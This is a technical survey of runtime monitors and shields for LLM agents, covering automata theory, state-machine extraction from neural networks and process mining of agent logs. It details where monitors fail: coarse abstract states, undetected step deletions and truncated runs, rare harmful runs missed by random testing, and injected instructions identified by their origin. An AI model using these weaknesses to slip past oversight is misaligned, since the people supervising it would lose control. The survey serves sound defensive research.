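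The rule that every `pay` must have a later `confirm` is not a safety property, because a run with an unconfirmed payment can always satisfy the rule with a later confirmation. An edit automaton enforces the rule by holding the payment back, while reporting success to the program, until the confirmation arrives. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never takes place. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce a class of rules they call renewal properties. In a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. The class includes every safety property, as well as rules that allow transactions to be temporarily incomplete.

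Holding back an action works only if nothing outside the monitor depends on it in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues give the counterexample of email, where a monitor cannot hold back a message until the reply arrives and then decide whether to send it. Many tool calls have the same problem because the agent needs their results to choose its next step.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that a shield that must decide on each irreversible call before it executes cannot enforce the rule both soundly and transparently. If it lets `pay` through, the agent may never confirm, but if it blocks `pay`, it disrupts any run that would have been confirmed. Such shields can enforce exactly those safety properties that allow at least one run and whose acceptable beginnings the shield's own automaton can recognise. Letting the shield replace a call with a different one does not enlarge this class,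 so edit automata have no extra power when actions are irreversible.

### When an abstract state merges too much

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) treats a monitor's state as the information the monitor tracks about the past. On this view, the designer must decide which histories may share a state.

An abstraction function φ is sound for a rule if, for any two histories h and h′ with φ(h) = φ(h′) and every continuation w, including the empty one, h followed by w violates the rule exactly when h′ followed by w does. If φ is not sound, some abstract state contains two histories for which the same continuation gives a violation in one case but not in the other. A monitor that sees only the abstract state must treat these histories alike, so it will either miss a violation in one or block a permitted step in the other.

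The last-activity model fails this condition at `summarise`, the state that run A and the leak share. Adding the fact "secret read" fixes this, and that fact is enough for a shield. A monitor that only observes must also record that a violation has occurred, because otherwise a run that leaked a secret and then saved it would share a state with a run that only saved it. The "violated" state in the automaton above records this.

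Fong studied monitors that remember the set of past activities but not their order. This set contains `read_secret` if the assistant has ever read a secret file, which is enough for a shield to apply the office rule. But suppose the company lets the assistant send a secret summary if it has used a `redact` tool since it last read a secret file. The history `read_secret`, `redact` gives the same set as `redact`, `read_secret`, but the assistant may send the summary only after the first. Fong uses this kind of argument to prove that set-based monitors are strictly weaker than monitors that remember the full history.

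They still cover some well-known rules. One is the "Chinese Wall" policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's. Another lets a program connect to remote sites or read the user's files, whichever it does first, but not both.

All of this assumes that the activities are defined correctly. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of sending must include them all. For the office assistant, sending includes saving to a folder that outsiders can open and putting text into a web address that it then visits.

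The origin of a tool call's argument can matter as much as which tool is called. In *ActGov* (2026), a shield for tool calls, an argument that is harmless when the user supplies it may be malicious when it comes from an untrusted email. The shield uses a language model only to sort such details into a fixed set of categories, then applies fixed rules to those categories. If the model picks the wrong category, the shield can still let a harmful call through while applying its rules correctly. *NOMOS* (2026) takes its facts from tool results rather than from the agent's language model, so its guarantee should not depend on which model drives the agent.

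### Combining a behaviour model with a monitor

The *product* of a monitor automaton and a behaviour model learned from logs tracks both at once. Each of its states pairs one state from each machine, and every activity updates both.

The last-activity machine learned from runs A and B has six states, and the monitor for the office rule has three. The agent can reach 9 of the 18 possible pairs of states. The machine's single `summarise` state becomes two states in the product, (summarise, clean) and (summarise, exposed). From (summarise, exposed), `send` leads to (send, violated), so a search of the product finds the leak before any agent has caused it.

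If the behaviour model is a Markov chain, the product can also give the probability of a violation from each undecided state. *Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee, 2019) computes in advance how likely each product state is to reach a violation within a fixed number of steps, and stores the results in a lookup table. The monitor then only has to find the current state and look up its probability.

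The product separates the verdicts, but both `summarise` states still inherit the last-activity chain's probability of 1/2 for `send`. To correct this, a designer can replay the logged runs through the product and count the transitions. The log contains one `send` and no `save` after (summarise, clean), and one `save` and no `send` after (summarise, exposed). The estimated probability of a leak therefore falls from 1/2 to 0, which fits the log but is based on a single run.

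### Errors in both directions

A monitor that flags every step a learned machine cannot follow inherits the machine's errors. The machine *over-approximates* legitimate behaviour if it accepts all legitimate runs and some others, which can let harmful runs pass. It *under-approximates* if it accepts only some legitimate runs, which causes false alarms. One machine can make both kinds of error. For example, the last-activity machine learned from runs A and B accepts the leak but rejects the harmless run `read_public`, `save`.

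The consequences reverse when a designer uses the machine to predict violations. If the machine accepts everything the agent could do and more, a search of the product may find violations that could never happen, but if the search finds none, the agent cannot commit one. If the machine omits some of the agent's possible behaviour, the agent may still commit a violation that the search missed.

More data or a better algorithm can often reduce both missed violations and false alarms, but only if the log records what distinguishes a violation from permitted behaviour. Suppose a company allows deletions only after a manager has approved them by phone, and the log records the `delete` call but not the phone call. Approved and unapproved deletions then leave identical records, so a monitor cannot tell them apart. If it flags every deletion, it catches all the unapproved ones but raises a false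 alarm on every approved one. If it flags a random 60%, its detection rate and false alarm rate are both 60%. No model of the same log can make the two rates differ. Kekatos and colleagues encountered this problem with recorded attacks, where the logs omitted approvals and detection rose and fell with false alarms.

The log often contains partial evidence, such as wording that makes an approval more or less likely. Ray shows that a limit applies here too. For any given information about a proposed call and any tolerated rate of missed violations, there is a lowest false alarm rate that any rule or combination of classifiers using that information can achieve. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. More information can lower this limit but cannot raise it.

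Ray also tested how well language models use a deciding fact when they have it, using 123 pairs of tool calls built from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Both calls in a pair had the same wording for the action and the instruction, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output. Without the origin, any judge scores 50%. With it, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of the pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion scored 50%. Recording the deciding fact is therefore necessary, but a weak judge may gain little or nothing from it.

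### When the past still changes the odds

A monitor that predicts risk needs abstract states that give correct verdicts and also satisfy the *Markov assumption*. Under this assumption, earlier history does not improve the forecast once the current state is known.

The Markov assumption can hold for a detailed model and fail once a designer merges some of its states. A grouping of states is *lumpable* if all states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each of the other groups. The groups then form a Markov chain themselves, wherever the run started.

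Suppose an office assistant writes a client report in one in ten of the runs that read a secret file, and private notes in the rest. At each step after reading the file, it leaks the secret with probability 0.3 if it is writing a report, and never if it is writing notes. If no leak occurs, it stays in the state "secret read, nothing sent since". That state merges two situations with different leak probabilities, so the grouping is not lumpable.

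Just after the agent reads the secret, the average risk of a leak at the next step is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. A monitor with a 5% limit on that average raises no alarm in any run, although the risk is 30% in the tenth of runs where the agent is writing a client report. If a step passes without a leak, the agent is slightly more likely to be writing notes. The probability that it is writing a client report falls from 10% to 0.07/0.97, or 7.2%, and the risk at the next step falls to 2.2%. A Markov chain on these states cannot represent this change, because the abstract state is the same as before.

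The fact "secret read" is still sound for the rule against sending. So an abstraction that is too coarse for a monitor to forecast forbidden calls can be good enough for a shield to block them.

One remedy is to add a fact that records whether the run is for a client. If the log does not contain this fact, the model can treat it as a hidden variable and update its probability after each step, as in the calculation that led to 7.2%. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee similarly uses a hidden variable to handle the ambiguity that can arise from merging activities with similar probabilities of leading to the outcome of interest.

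A Markov decision process needs a weaker assumption, which covers only the outcomes of actions and not how the agent chooses its actions. In the office example, the client affects whether the assistant sends the message, but not what the mail server does with it. Merging the two kinds of run therefore does not make this kind of model less accurate.

Baheri and Wei also calculate how much their bound on the risk rises if their assumption fails to a limited degree. Suppose that, for the same abstract state and action, different histories give outcome probabilities whose absolute differences add up to at most η. Over a task of T steps, the bound then rises by at most Tη/2. With T = 10 and η = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points, twice the 5% total risk they allowed in their file-system test. Tests on logs can disprove the assumption but cannot confirm it.

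By blocking a call, the shield can also change the probability of later violations. Ray describes two systems that produce identical logs as long as no call is blocked. After a blocked call, one does something harmless, while the other may propose another violation. Logs from unguarded runs are the same for both systems, so they cannot be used to determine how often the shield will have to intervene.

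### Rules about particular payees and files

Suppose a payments assistant may transfer money only to a payee whose details it has looked up earlier in the run. The monitor must track each payee separately, because if it recorded only that some payee had been looked up, it would allow the assistant to look up Alice and then pay Mallory. Any two different sets of looked-up payees permit different transfers, so by the soundness condition they need different abstract states. With 20 possible payees, that makes 2²⁰ states, or about a million. If payees can have any name, no finite number of states is sufficient.

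*First-order temporal logic* can express the rule in one line because it has variables for data as well as operators for time:

G ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ lookup(p))

The symbol ∀p means "for every payee p", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". Kekatos and colleagues write their rules for payees and approvals in a version of this logic that can also limit how long ago the earlier event may have happened, for example to require consent within the last 24 hours.

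A monitor for the formula can keep a table of the payees looked up so far and search it before each transfer, so it need not list a million states in advance. After 20 lookups the table has at most 20 entries. The monitor's memory is finite at any moment, but no fixed size is enough for every run.

Ray's model of a shield has this kind of memory. It combines a finite-state machine with a few stored values and a set of counters, one for each recipient or other key. A rule that caps the total transferred to any recipient in a day needs one counter for each recipient and day. The shield blocks a call if the proposed amount would push the matching counter over the cap.

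Checking one call in this way is easy, but analysing the rules in advance can be much harder. A designer may want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a mistake could make the rules useless. Ray proves that no algorithm can always answer this question if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and may test them for zero. If counters only increase and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, an algorithm can always answer it, using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules. These restrictions still allow spending caps and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access".

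A designer can also keep the finite-state machine and move the table into the abstraction function. Before each transfer, ordinary code searches the run's record for the payee and labels the step `transfer_known` or `transfer_unknown`. The machine only has to forbid `transfer_unknown`. It has few states and is easy to inspect, but its guarantee depends on the code that matches the names. If that code treats two payees called J. Smith as the same person, the machine will allow a transfer to the wrong one.

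## Evidence from automata extracted from neural networks

Researchers were extracting state machines from neural networks decades before LLM agents existed. In most of their experiments they chose the language the network had to learn, so they could compare the extracted machine with both the network and the correct answer, which is rarely possible for an agent.

### Dividing up the hidden states

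A *recurrent neural network* reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which is all it retains of the sequence so far. The hidden state has the same role as a monitor's abstract state, but it can take a practically unlimited number of values. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed that these values tend to cluster in trained networks and hypothesised that the clusters correspond to the states of the automaton the network has learned.

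Their algorithm approximates the clusters with a grid. It divides the range of each of the hidden state's N numbers into q equal intervals, which gives qᴺ possible cells. Starting from the network's initial state, the algorithm feeds in each symbol, records the cell containing the new hidden state, and repeats this from every new cell. The first hidden state to reach a cell represents the whole cell. When no new cells appear, the visited cells become the states of an automaton, and a standard procedure merges equivalent ones. In an example with N = 2 and q = 3, the search visited six of the nine cells. The resulting automaton accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s that don't contain three 0s in a row.

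Several grids may give different automata that all classify the training strings correctly. Omlin and Giles chose the coarsest such grid, which in their experiments also gave the smallest automaton. They tested this choice on networks with eight numbers in the hidden state, trained on strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. On average, networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 4.59% of test strings of length 1,000. The smallest automata misclassified 0.02%, and the automata from finer grids misclassified 4.41%.

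The small automata were therefore better descriptions of the intended language than of the networks. If a network is wrong on 4.59% of strings and its automaton on 0.02%, the two must disagree on at least 4.57%. Such an automaton helps recover the rule but is little use for predicting the network's mistakes, because it reproduces almost none of them. Extraction also cannot recover a rule that the network has barely learned. With 100 training strings, the networks misclassified 47% of the long strings and the smallest automata misclassified 37%.

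### The network as teacher

The grid becomes impractical for larger networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tested it in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* on networks whose hidden state has at least 50 numbers. They split each number's range into only two intervals, but this still gives 2⁵⁰ cells or more. The search was unfinished after 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had over 60,000 states and could follow almost no sequences of length 1,000.

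Their own method uses L*, the algorithm that learns by asking a teacher questions, with the trained network as the teacher. The network can answer a membership query directly, because it labels any sequence as accepted or rejected. It cannot judge whether a whole automaton is correct, so the method checks the automaton against a partition of the hidden states:

1. Put all hidden states in one cell.
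2. Let L* query the network until it can propose an automaton. L* always proposes the smallest automaton for the language in question.
3. Explore the proposed automaton and the cells in parallel, shortest sequences first, while feeding the same symbols to the network.
4. If the network and the automaton label a sequence differently, give it to L* as a counterexample and return to step 2.
5. If one cell matches two different states of the automaton, find a continuation that the automaton accepts from one state and rejects from the other. Run the network on both sequences with that continuation added. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either, return that sequence to L* as a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the cell has merged two situations that the network distinguishes, so split the cell and repeat step 3.
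6. Stop when the exploration ends without a conflict or time runs out.

Every state of the final automaton thus reflects a difference in how the network labels some sequences. The automaton may still differ from the network when no conflicts are found, because the partition may be too coarse to expose the difference. One extraction stopped at two states for a network trained on a five-state language. To make such early stops less likely, the method splits the first cell along ten dimensions at once, and each later split adds only one cell.

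Step 5 applies the soundness condition for abstract states by splitting a state when a single continuation gives different verdicts after two histories that reach it. A developer can use the same test on labelled agent runs, for example to split the `summarise` state in the last-activity model of the office assistant. If no leak was recorded, a person or a stated rule has to supply the verdict on that run.

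### Perfect scores and wrong languages

Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1 whose automata have at most five states. It recovered each of them in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on random languages with five or ten states, and 36 of the extracted automata matched the intended language exactly. Of the 18 automata extracted for ten-state languages, 17 had between 9 and 11 states and one had 155. In five of the six groups of ten-state experiments, the automata agreed with the networks on more than 99.8% of new sequences on average. In the other group, average agreement was between 92% and 94%.

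The results for four harder languages were less tidy. All four networks in the table classified every training sequence correctly, and the last three also correctly classified all 2,000 sequences in a separate test set.

| Language | Symbols | Last automaton proposed | Agreement on training sequences | The network wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced parentheses among letters | 28 | correct up to 8 levels of nesting | 99.98% | an unbalanced sequence |
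| Simple email addresses | 38 | 134 states | close to chance | `25.net` |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters | 31 | 118 states | 100% | `aca11` |
| Simple lists in brackets | 8 | 441 states | 100% | a list with no closing bracket |

No finite-state machine can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth, so each new automaton only added more levels of nesting. The other languages have small automata. For the digits, L* produced the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds, and the method took another 85 seconds to find that the network accepts `aca11`, which contains no digit above 1. The later automata grew because they had to reproduce the network's mistakes.

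Random testing missed these mistakes. When a version of the method searched for counterexamples by random sampling on the email network, it found none in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. A random string drawn from an alphabet of 38 characters almost never resembles an email address, so a poor automaton and the network can agree on nearly every sample by rejecting it. Tests of an agent monitor have the same weakness if harmful runs are rare. A high score on typical runs reveals little about the unusual runs an attacker would look for, so a directed search for disagreements is a better test.

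### Markov chains that flag abnormal inputs

*Weighted automata* attach numbers to transitions, so they can represent how likely a step is, which an automaton that only accepts or rejects cannot do. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) note that researchers have used the same query-and-counterexample approach to extract weighted automata from neural networks.

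Other researchers dropped the queries and counted transitions between groups of hidden states. In *DeepStellar* (2019), Du, Xie and colleagues used such counts to try to detect *adversarial inputs* to speech and handwritten-digit networks. An attacker alters these inputs slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. They ran training data through each network and compressed its hidden states from up to 4,096 dimensions to two, three or six. They then divided each dimension into 5 to 80 intervals and estimated a Markov chain from the transitions between the resulting cells. For one speech network, the chain had from 26 states to 15.8 million, depending on the grid.

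To check a recording, the detector converts the network's transcript back to speech and feeds this clean version to the network. A genuine recording should visit much the same cells as the clean version. The detector measures their similarity as the number of cells both visit divided by the number at least one visits, or makes the same calculation with transitions. A classifier trained on genuine and adversarial recordings then sets the similarity threshold. The detector uses the Markov chain's states and transitions but not its probabilities.

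Du and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial input looks more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 50%. Their best results were 89.3% for speech and 96.6% for digits. They call the second figure accuracy in their abstract, but it is an AUROC, which does not determine how many attacks a monitor would catch at a tolerable false alarm rate.

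The results depended heavily on the choice of grid. For speech, the best result came from a model with 595 states. Doubling the number of intervals on each of the three dimensions gave 3,811 states and reduced the AUROC to 85.3%. Doubling it again gave 26,154 states and an AUROC of 50.5%, no better than guessing, probably because even two recordings of the same sentence share almost no cells on a very fine grid, so everything looks abnormal. The best result for digits came from a model with 78,259 states, so a grid that suits one network may fail on another. Each best result is the highest of 26 combinations of grid and similarity measure, so a developer who has to choose a combination before seeing any attacks may do worse.

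*DeepCover* (2024) uses state machines to predict when a recurrent network will make ordinary errors. It groups the network's hidden states into a chosen number of clusters with the k-means algorithm, then trains a separate classifier to make the prediction from features of the resulting states.

*LUNA* (Song, Xie et al., 2023) extended the approach to language models. It records hidden states while the model processes text, compresses and groups them, and fits a Markov chain or a hidden Markov model. It then adds a measure of how well the outputs met some requirement, such as truthfulness, and uses the result to flag abnormal behaviour. Across three language models, seven datasets and 180 settings, the AUROC for adversarial inputs reached 83%. At that level, the method still misranks about one in six pairs of one adversarial and one normal input. As with speech, the results depended heavily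 on how the hidden states were compressed and grouped.

These detectors look for unusual inputs and faulty answers, so their detection figures don't measure how well such a method would catch a leak made up of ordinary steps.

### Transformers

Current language models are *transformers*, which can consult all earlier symbols at each step and carry no single hidden state forward. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore first approximates the transformer with a system that has a continuous state, then applies L* to the approximation. Adriaensen and Maene object that the extracted states belong to the approximation. They instead use the transformer's own activations just before its output as the state, and extend the method of Weiss and colleagues to *Moore machines*, which give each state one of several labels rather than just "accept" or "reject".

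The tests used one-layer transformers that represent each symbol with 16 numbers, which makes them tiny compared with any LLM. The transformers trained on sequences of 32 symbols and had to predict the target machine's state on sequences of 100. The method recovered the exact target machine from 17 of 18 transformers, three for each of six simple languages.

Extraction failed on *parity*, the language of sequences with an odd number of 1s. A two-state machine can recognise this language, but the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. Near the end of the long sequences, the extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions only 49.6% of the time. A network trained on a task that a two-state machine can perform may therefore not behave like a small machine.

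When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid sequences, the transformers did not learn the state that a sequence enters after an illegal symbol and can never leave. A monitor trained only on logs of harmless runs could have the same gap and might return to normal verdicts after a violation. The hand-written automaton for the office rule avoids this because its "violated" state is permanent.

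They also found that sequence accuracy, a common measure, can give a perfect score to a transformer that has learned the wrong language. It counts how many valid sequences the transformer accepts, so a transformer that accepted every sequence would also score perfectly. Replay fitness has the same flaw when the test log contains only harmless runs.

### Reasoning steps as Markov states

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) modelled this reasoning as a Markov chain, using three open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and six datasets of mathematical, factual and everyday questions. They split the reasoning into steps and described each step by 64 numbers computed from the model's hidden states. Using k-means, they grouped the steps into five Markov states and counted the transitions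 between them.

They read the steps in each cluster and gave the clusters names such as "problem framing" and "answer synthesis". They report that most answers to questions about social situations move from describing the scenario to evaluating the options and then to a conclusion. However, the names are not well supported, because in their table for one model, "scenario description" comes fourth of the five states by typical position, after "answer synthesis".

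The method itself also produces some of the order it finds. The 64 numbers are the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that accumulates over the steps, which cannot decrease as the text gets longer, so the clusters partly reflect how much the language model has already written. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the chain predicts later steps or detects wrong answers, so their result describes reasoning but gives no evidence about monitoring. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) uses the same kind of clustering to analyse the internal dynamics of reasoning.

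*Think Less, Know More* (Sui, Li and Song, 2026) sorts reasoning steps by the language model's uncertainty and uses no transition probabilities. If uncertainty at a step is well above its recent average, the system adds retrieved facts. If the model is confident but has written more than 2,000 tokens, the system has it summarise. Training on the shortened reasoning cut the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 59.9% on average and raised its accuracy on mathematics problems by 4.8 percentage points. This shows that a very coarse state can be useful for deciding when to intervene, at least when the goal is shorter reasoning. *ATLAS*, which learns Markov chains from agent logs, cites this paper for the idea of clustering reasoning steps into Markov states, but that description fits the work of Yu and colleagues better.

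Theoretical papers assume a Markov chain instead of extracting one. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) models reasoning as long stretches of easy steps within a cluster of similar statements, with rare jumps between clusters. If real reasoning works this way, the jumps are the most informative transitions but also the hardest to estimate from a log, because they are rare. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) allows each step its own transition probabilities, because different steps may require different operations. A single table of probabilities, like the one Yu and colleagues estimate, would average over these differences.

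### From networks to agents

Membership queries are harder to answer for an agent that samples its next step than for a recurrent network, which answers almost instantly and always gives the same answer. To find out whether the office assistant would ever `send` after `read_secret` and `summarise`, a tester has to put it in that situation and run it repeatedly. If it sends the email 1% of the time, the tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Stopping earlier may produce a false "no", and Weiss and colleagues warn that L* does not tolerate errors in the answers. The tester also needs a sandbox, since a real email cannot be taken back, and the results apply to the real office only as far as the sandbox resembles it.

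The networks of Weiss and colleagues read between 2 and 38 symbols, all known in advance. An agent's tool calls contain file names, commands and messages in free text. *ATLAS* turns these into symbols by having a language model propose categories for an agent's commands and their results, merge similar ones, and then label every step. The refinement method of Weiss and colleagues can split a state that is too coarse, but it takes the symbols as given, so it cannot separate a harmless command from a harmful one with the same label.

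Access to hidden states is another obstacle. Song and colleagues and Yu and colleagues worked with open models because their methods need these internal values. A developer who runs an open model can record them, but one who uses a language model through a company's interface usually cannot see them. Hidden states might distinguish two situations that look identical in the log, but they cannot show facts that never reached the language model, such as who else can open the folder where the agent saved a file.

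A recurrent network's next hidden state depends only on its current one and the next symbol, but an agent's next situation also depends on files, servers and other people. If a company changes the permissions on a folder, the same `save` may leak data even though the language model hasn't changed. An automaton extracted from the language model alone would not capture this change.

Extraction with queries does suit one part of an agent system, a neural network used as the monitor. Suppose a company trains a small recurrent network to classify sequences of the five office tools as harmless or harmful. The alphabet is fixed, each sequence always gets the same verdict, and a tester can submit millions of sequences without sending any email. The tester could extract an automaton from the classifier and compare it with the three-state automaton for the office rule. If the classifier rejects the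 leak with one `summarise` call but accepts it with two, the tester could find the gap before an attacker does, much as the search on the email network found `25.net`.

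## Evidence from recorded runs: how far agent behaviour compresses

Most models of LLM agents are built from logs, because querying an agent is slow and its actions can have real effects. The methods for building and judging these models come largely from process mining.

### Fitness and precision

Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth, in *COMPASS*, explain how the field's terms apply to agents. An *event log* is a table with one row per event, recording at least its run, activity and time. *Discovery* builds a model from the log. *Conformance checking* compares a log with a model, which may come from discovery or be written by hand to specify what should happen. Elkoussy and Perez adapt conformance checking to tool calls with their arguments.

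*Replay* and *alignment* are two common ways to compare a run with a state machine. Replay feeds the run to the machine and counts the steps the machine can follow. The last-activity machine built from runs A and B can follow only the first step of `read_public`, `send`, so the replay fitness is 1/2. An alignment finds the complete path through the machine that differs least from the run. Here that path is run A, and the only difference is a skipped `summarise` step. Replay instead places the fault at `send`.

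High fitness is easy to achieve, because a machine with a single state and a loop for every activity can follow any run. Process miners call this a *flower model*, because the loops look like petals when drawn. Buijs, van Dongen and van der Aalst (2013), in *Quality Dimensions in Process Discovery*, therefore consider three qualities besides fitness: precision, generalisation and simplicity. *Precision* is low if the model allows much that the log does not contain. *Generalisation* is the ability to accept legitimate runs that are missing from the log.

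One way to calculate precision is to count, before each step in the logged runs, the activities that ever followed the same sequence of earlier steps in the log, then divide the total by the total number of activities the model allows at those points. For runs A and B, the flower model has a precision of 8/30, or 0.27, and the last-activity machine has 8/10, or 0.8. Both have a fitness of 1. The last-activity machine loses precision only after `summarise`, where it always allows both `send` and `save`, which is also why it accepts the leak.

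Cho and colleagues ran standard discovery algorithms on agent logs and got models that resemble flower models, which allow activities in almost any order. The Inductive Miner's fitness rounded to 1.00 on all the datasets they list, but its precision was between 0.10 and 0.46, and the Heuristics Miner's was between 0.20 and 0.80. These figures are not comparable with the results for their own machines, which they judge by the share of random and shuffled runs that a machine rejects.

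### Twelve datasets, one construction

Cho and colleagues applied their last-activity method to twelve public datasets. For each dataset, they wrote the labelling rules, built a machine from 80% of the runs and replayed the other 20% on it. The table compares the sizes of their machines with those built by Alergia, which merges states whose continuations have similar frequencies.

| Dataset | Task | Runs | Activities | States, last activity | States, Alergia |
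|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | coding | 500 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 35 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 8,337 | 24 | 25 | 149 |
| Mind2Web | web browsing | 500 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| AgentNet | desktop programs | 5,000 | 24 | 25 | 45 |
| OSWorld | desktop programs | 2,166 | 26 | 27 | 31 |
| GUI-Odyssey | phone apps | 7,735 | 6 | 7 | 24 |
| τ²-bench airline | customer service | 800 | 17 | 18 | 23 |
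| τ²-bench retail | customer service | 1,824 | 18 | 19 | 25 |
| τ²-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 75 |
| ATBench | safety test | 1,000 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Who&When | several agents | 184 | 8 | 9 | 12 |

The last-activity machine has one state per activity plus a start state, so an agent that chose tools at random would produce the same number of states. The state counts, and their consistency across random splits of the data, are therefore not evidence of how orderly the agents were.

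On every dataset, the machine had a fitness of at least 0.997 on unseen runs, even though most runs were new when taken as a whole. In the SWE-agent data, which records a coding agent trying to fix reported software bugs, 82% of runs follow a path that no other run shares. The runs combine familiar pairs of steps in new ways. The SWE-agent machine uses only 51 of the 600 transitions that its states and activities permit.

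Alergia achieved about the same fitness with up to six times as many states. Cho and colleagues consider the extra states a disadvantage, but a monitor may need them to distinguish between situations in which the last activity was the same.

The comparison with RPNI is less informative. Cho and colleagues report that their machines are 15 to 3,036 times smaller than RPNI's, which had between 382 and 63,897 states. In the office example, RPNI without forbidden runs merged everything into one state. The version of RPNI used by Cho and colleagues treats merges as unsafe without such runs and leaves a nearly complete prefix tree, often after reaching a two-minute time limit. The ratio therefore mostly compares the size of the log with the size of the alphabet.

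### Shuffled runs and single changes

The machines rejected every random run and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones, but this result is weaker than it sounds because a single disallowed transition is enough for rejection. SWE-agent runs average 87 steps, and even a machine that allowed 90% of all transitions would accept a random run of that length only about once in 10,000 tries.

Changing one step is a harder test. Cho and colleagues made single changes to unseen runs from seven datasets and counted how often the machine noticed:

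| Change | Share of altered runs rejected |
|---|---|
| Insert a step | 90–100% |
| Swap two neighbouring steps | 93–100% |
| Replace a step | 77–100% |
| Delete a step | 61–98% |

Deletion was hardest to detect on τ²-bench telecom, where 39% of the shortened runs still passed. If an agent does a, b and c, the machine can't detect that b was deleted when c has also directly followed a in some other run. Deletion may be the most important of the four changes for a monitor to detect, because an agent that skips an identity check produces this kind of run. Cutting off the end of a run had no effect on fitness, since the machine accepts every prefix of a run it accepts. It would therefore not detect an agent that stopped before a compulsory last step.

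*Re-Thinking Process Mining in the AI-Based Agents Era* (Berti, Maatallah et al., 2024) gives another example of information lost by recording only consecutive pairs. If a company pays the same invoice twice with other steps in between, the directly-follows graph does not show the repeated payment, but a list of complete sequences does.

### Turn-taking

Much of the regularity in these machines comes from turn-taking between the agent and its environment. In the SWE-agent log, user messages carry the results of the agent's commands and make up 49.9% of all steps. The entropy of the next step, which measures how uncertain it is, falls from 2.16 bits to 1.06 bits once the previous activity is known. If every other step is a user message, knowing whose turn it is accounts for 1 bit of this 1.10-bit fall.

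The machine's state holds almost no information about the order of the agent's commands. After a user message, the state is "user message", whatever command came before. Cho and colleagues describe a loop between searching and navigating, and another between editing and running code, but both loops pass through this state. The agent's previous command does help to predict the next one, since knowing the last two activities reduces the entropy further, to 0.80 bits, but a machine whose state records only the last activity cannot use it.

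The same thing would happen in the office if the log recorded every tool's output as a step called `result`. Each tool call would lead to the state `result`, and from there the machine would allow any tool that had ever followed a result. It would even accept `read_secret`, `result`, `send`, although no logged run goes straight from reading a file to sending an email.

For predicting the next step, such a machine is equivalent to a *bigram model*, a table of how often each activity follows another. Cho and colleagues found that the two agreed to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets. Across five of them, the machine's average surprise was 0.93 bits per step, compared with 2.44 bits for a model that knows only how common each activity is. The best predictor, which also used longer histories, reached 0.73 bits. One step of memory therefore gives most of the benefit, but a monitor may need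 some of the information in longer histories.

They also gave GPT-4.1-mini the machine's transition probabilities and common continuations and asked it to predict the next recorded step. On all eight datasets, it did better with this information than with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that supplies typical sequences from successful runs, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. But in the example prompt they print, the right answer is simply that a tool's output follows the tool call. Their score of 100% on SWE-smith is also hard to reconcile with the 0.63 bits of uncertainty they measured there, or with the 85.8% that a small neural network scored.

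### One machine for four language models

Cho and colleagues conclude that the structure of these runs depends more on the surrounding system than on the language model. Their evidence comes from τ²-bench, where GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025, carried out the same customer-service tasks with the same tools. In each of the three domains, one machine replays every model's runs with a fitness of 1.000.

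However, they built that machine from the runs of all four models, so each model contributed its own transitions. When they built a machine from one model's runs and replayed another model's runs on it, the average fitness was 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. The test runs in these domains average about 25, 28 and 63 steps. A monitor that flagged every unknown transition would therefore raise roughly 0.6 to 1 alarms per run after the language model changed.

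The models share most of their structure, with between 80% and 92% of the transitions forming a common core. A failure predictor trained on one model still works on another, though its average AUROC falls from 0.877 to 0.786. But a monitor that treats every unfamiliar step as an attack needs the models to agree almost completely.

### Predicting failure

Replay fitness alone does not predict whether an agent will fail at its task, with an AUROC of about 0.50, the same as guessing. Failed runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones. On τ²-bench, machines built separately from successful and failed runs have the same structure.

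On SWE-agent, the machine built from successful runs has 9 states, and the one built from failed runs has 25. But failures are 84% of the runs, so rare activities were far more likely to appear somewhere among them, and all 16 extra states come from the labelling rules parsing tool output in unusual ways.

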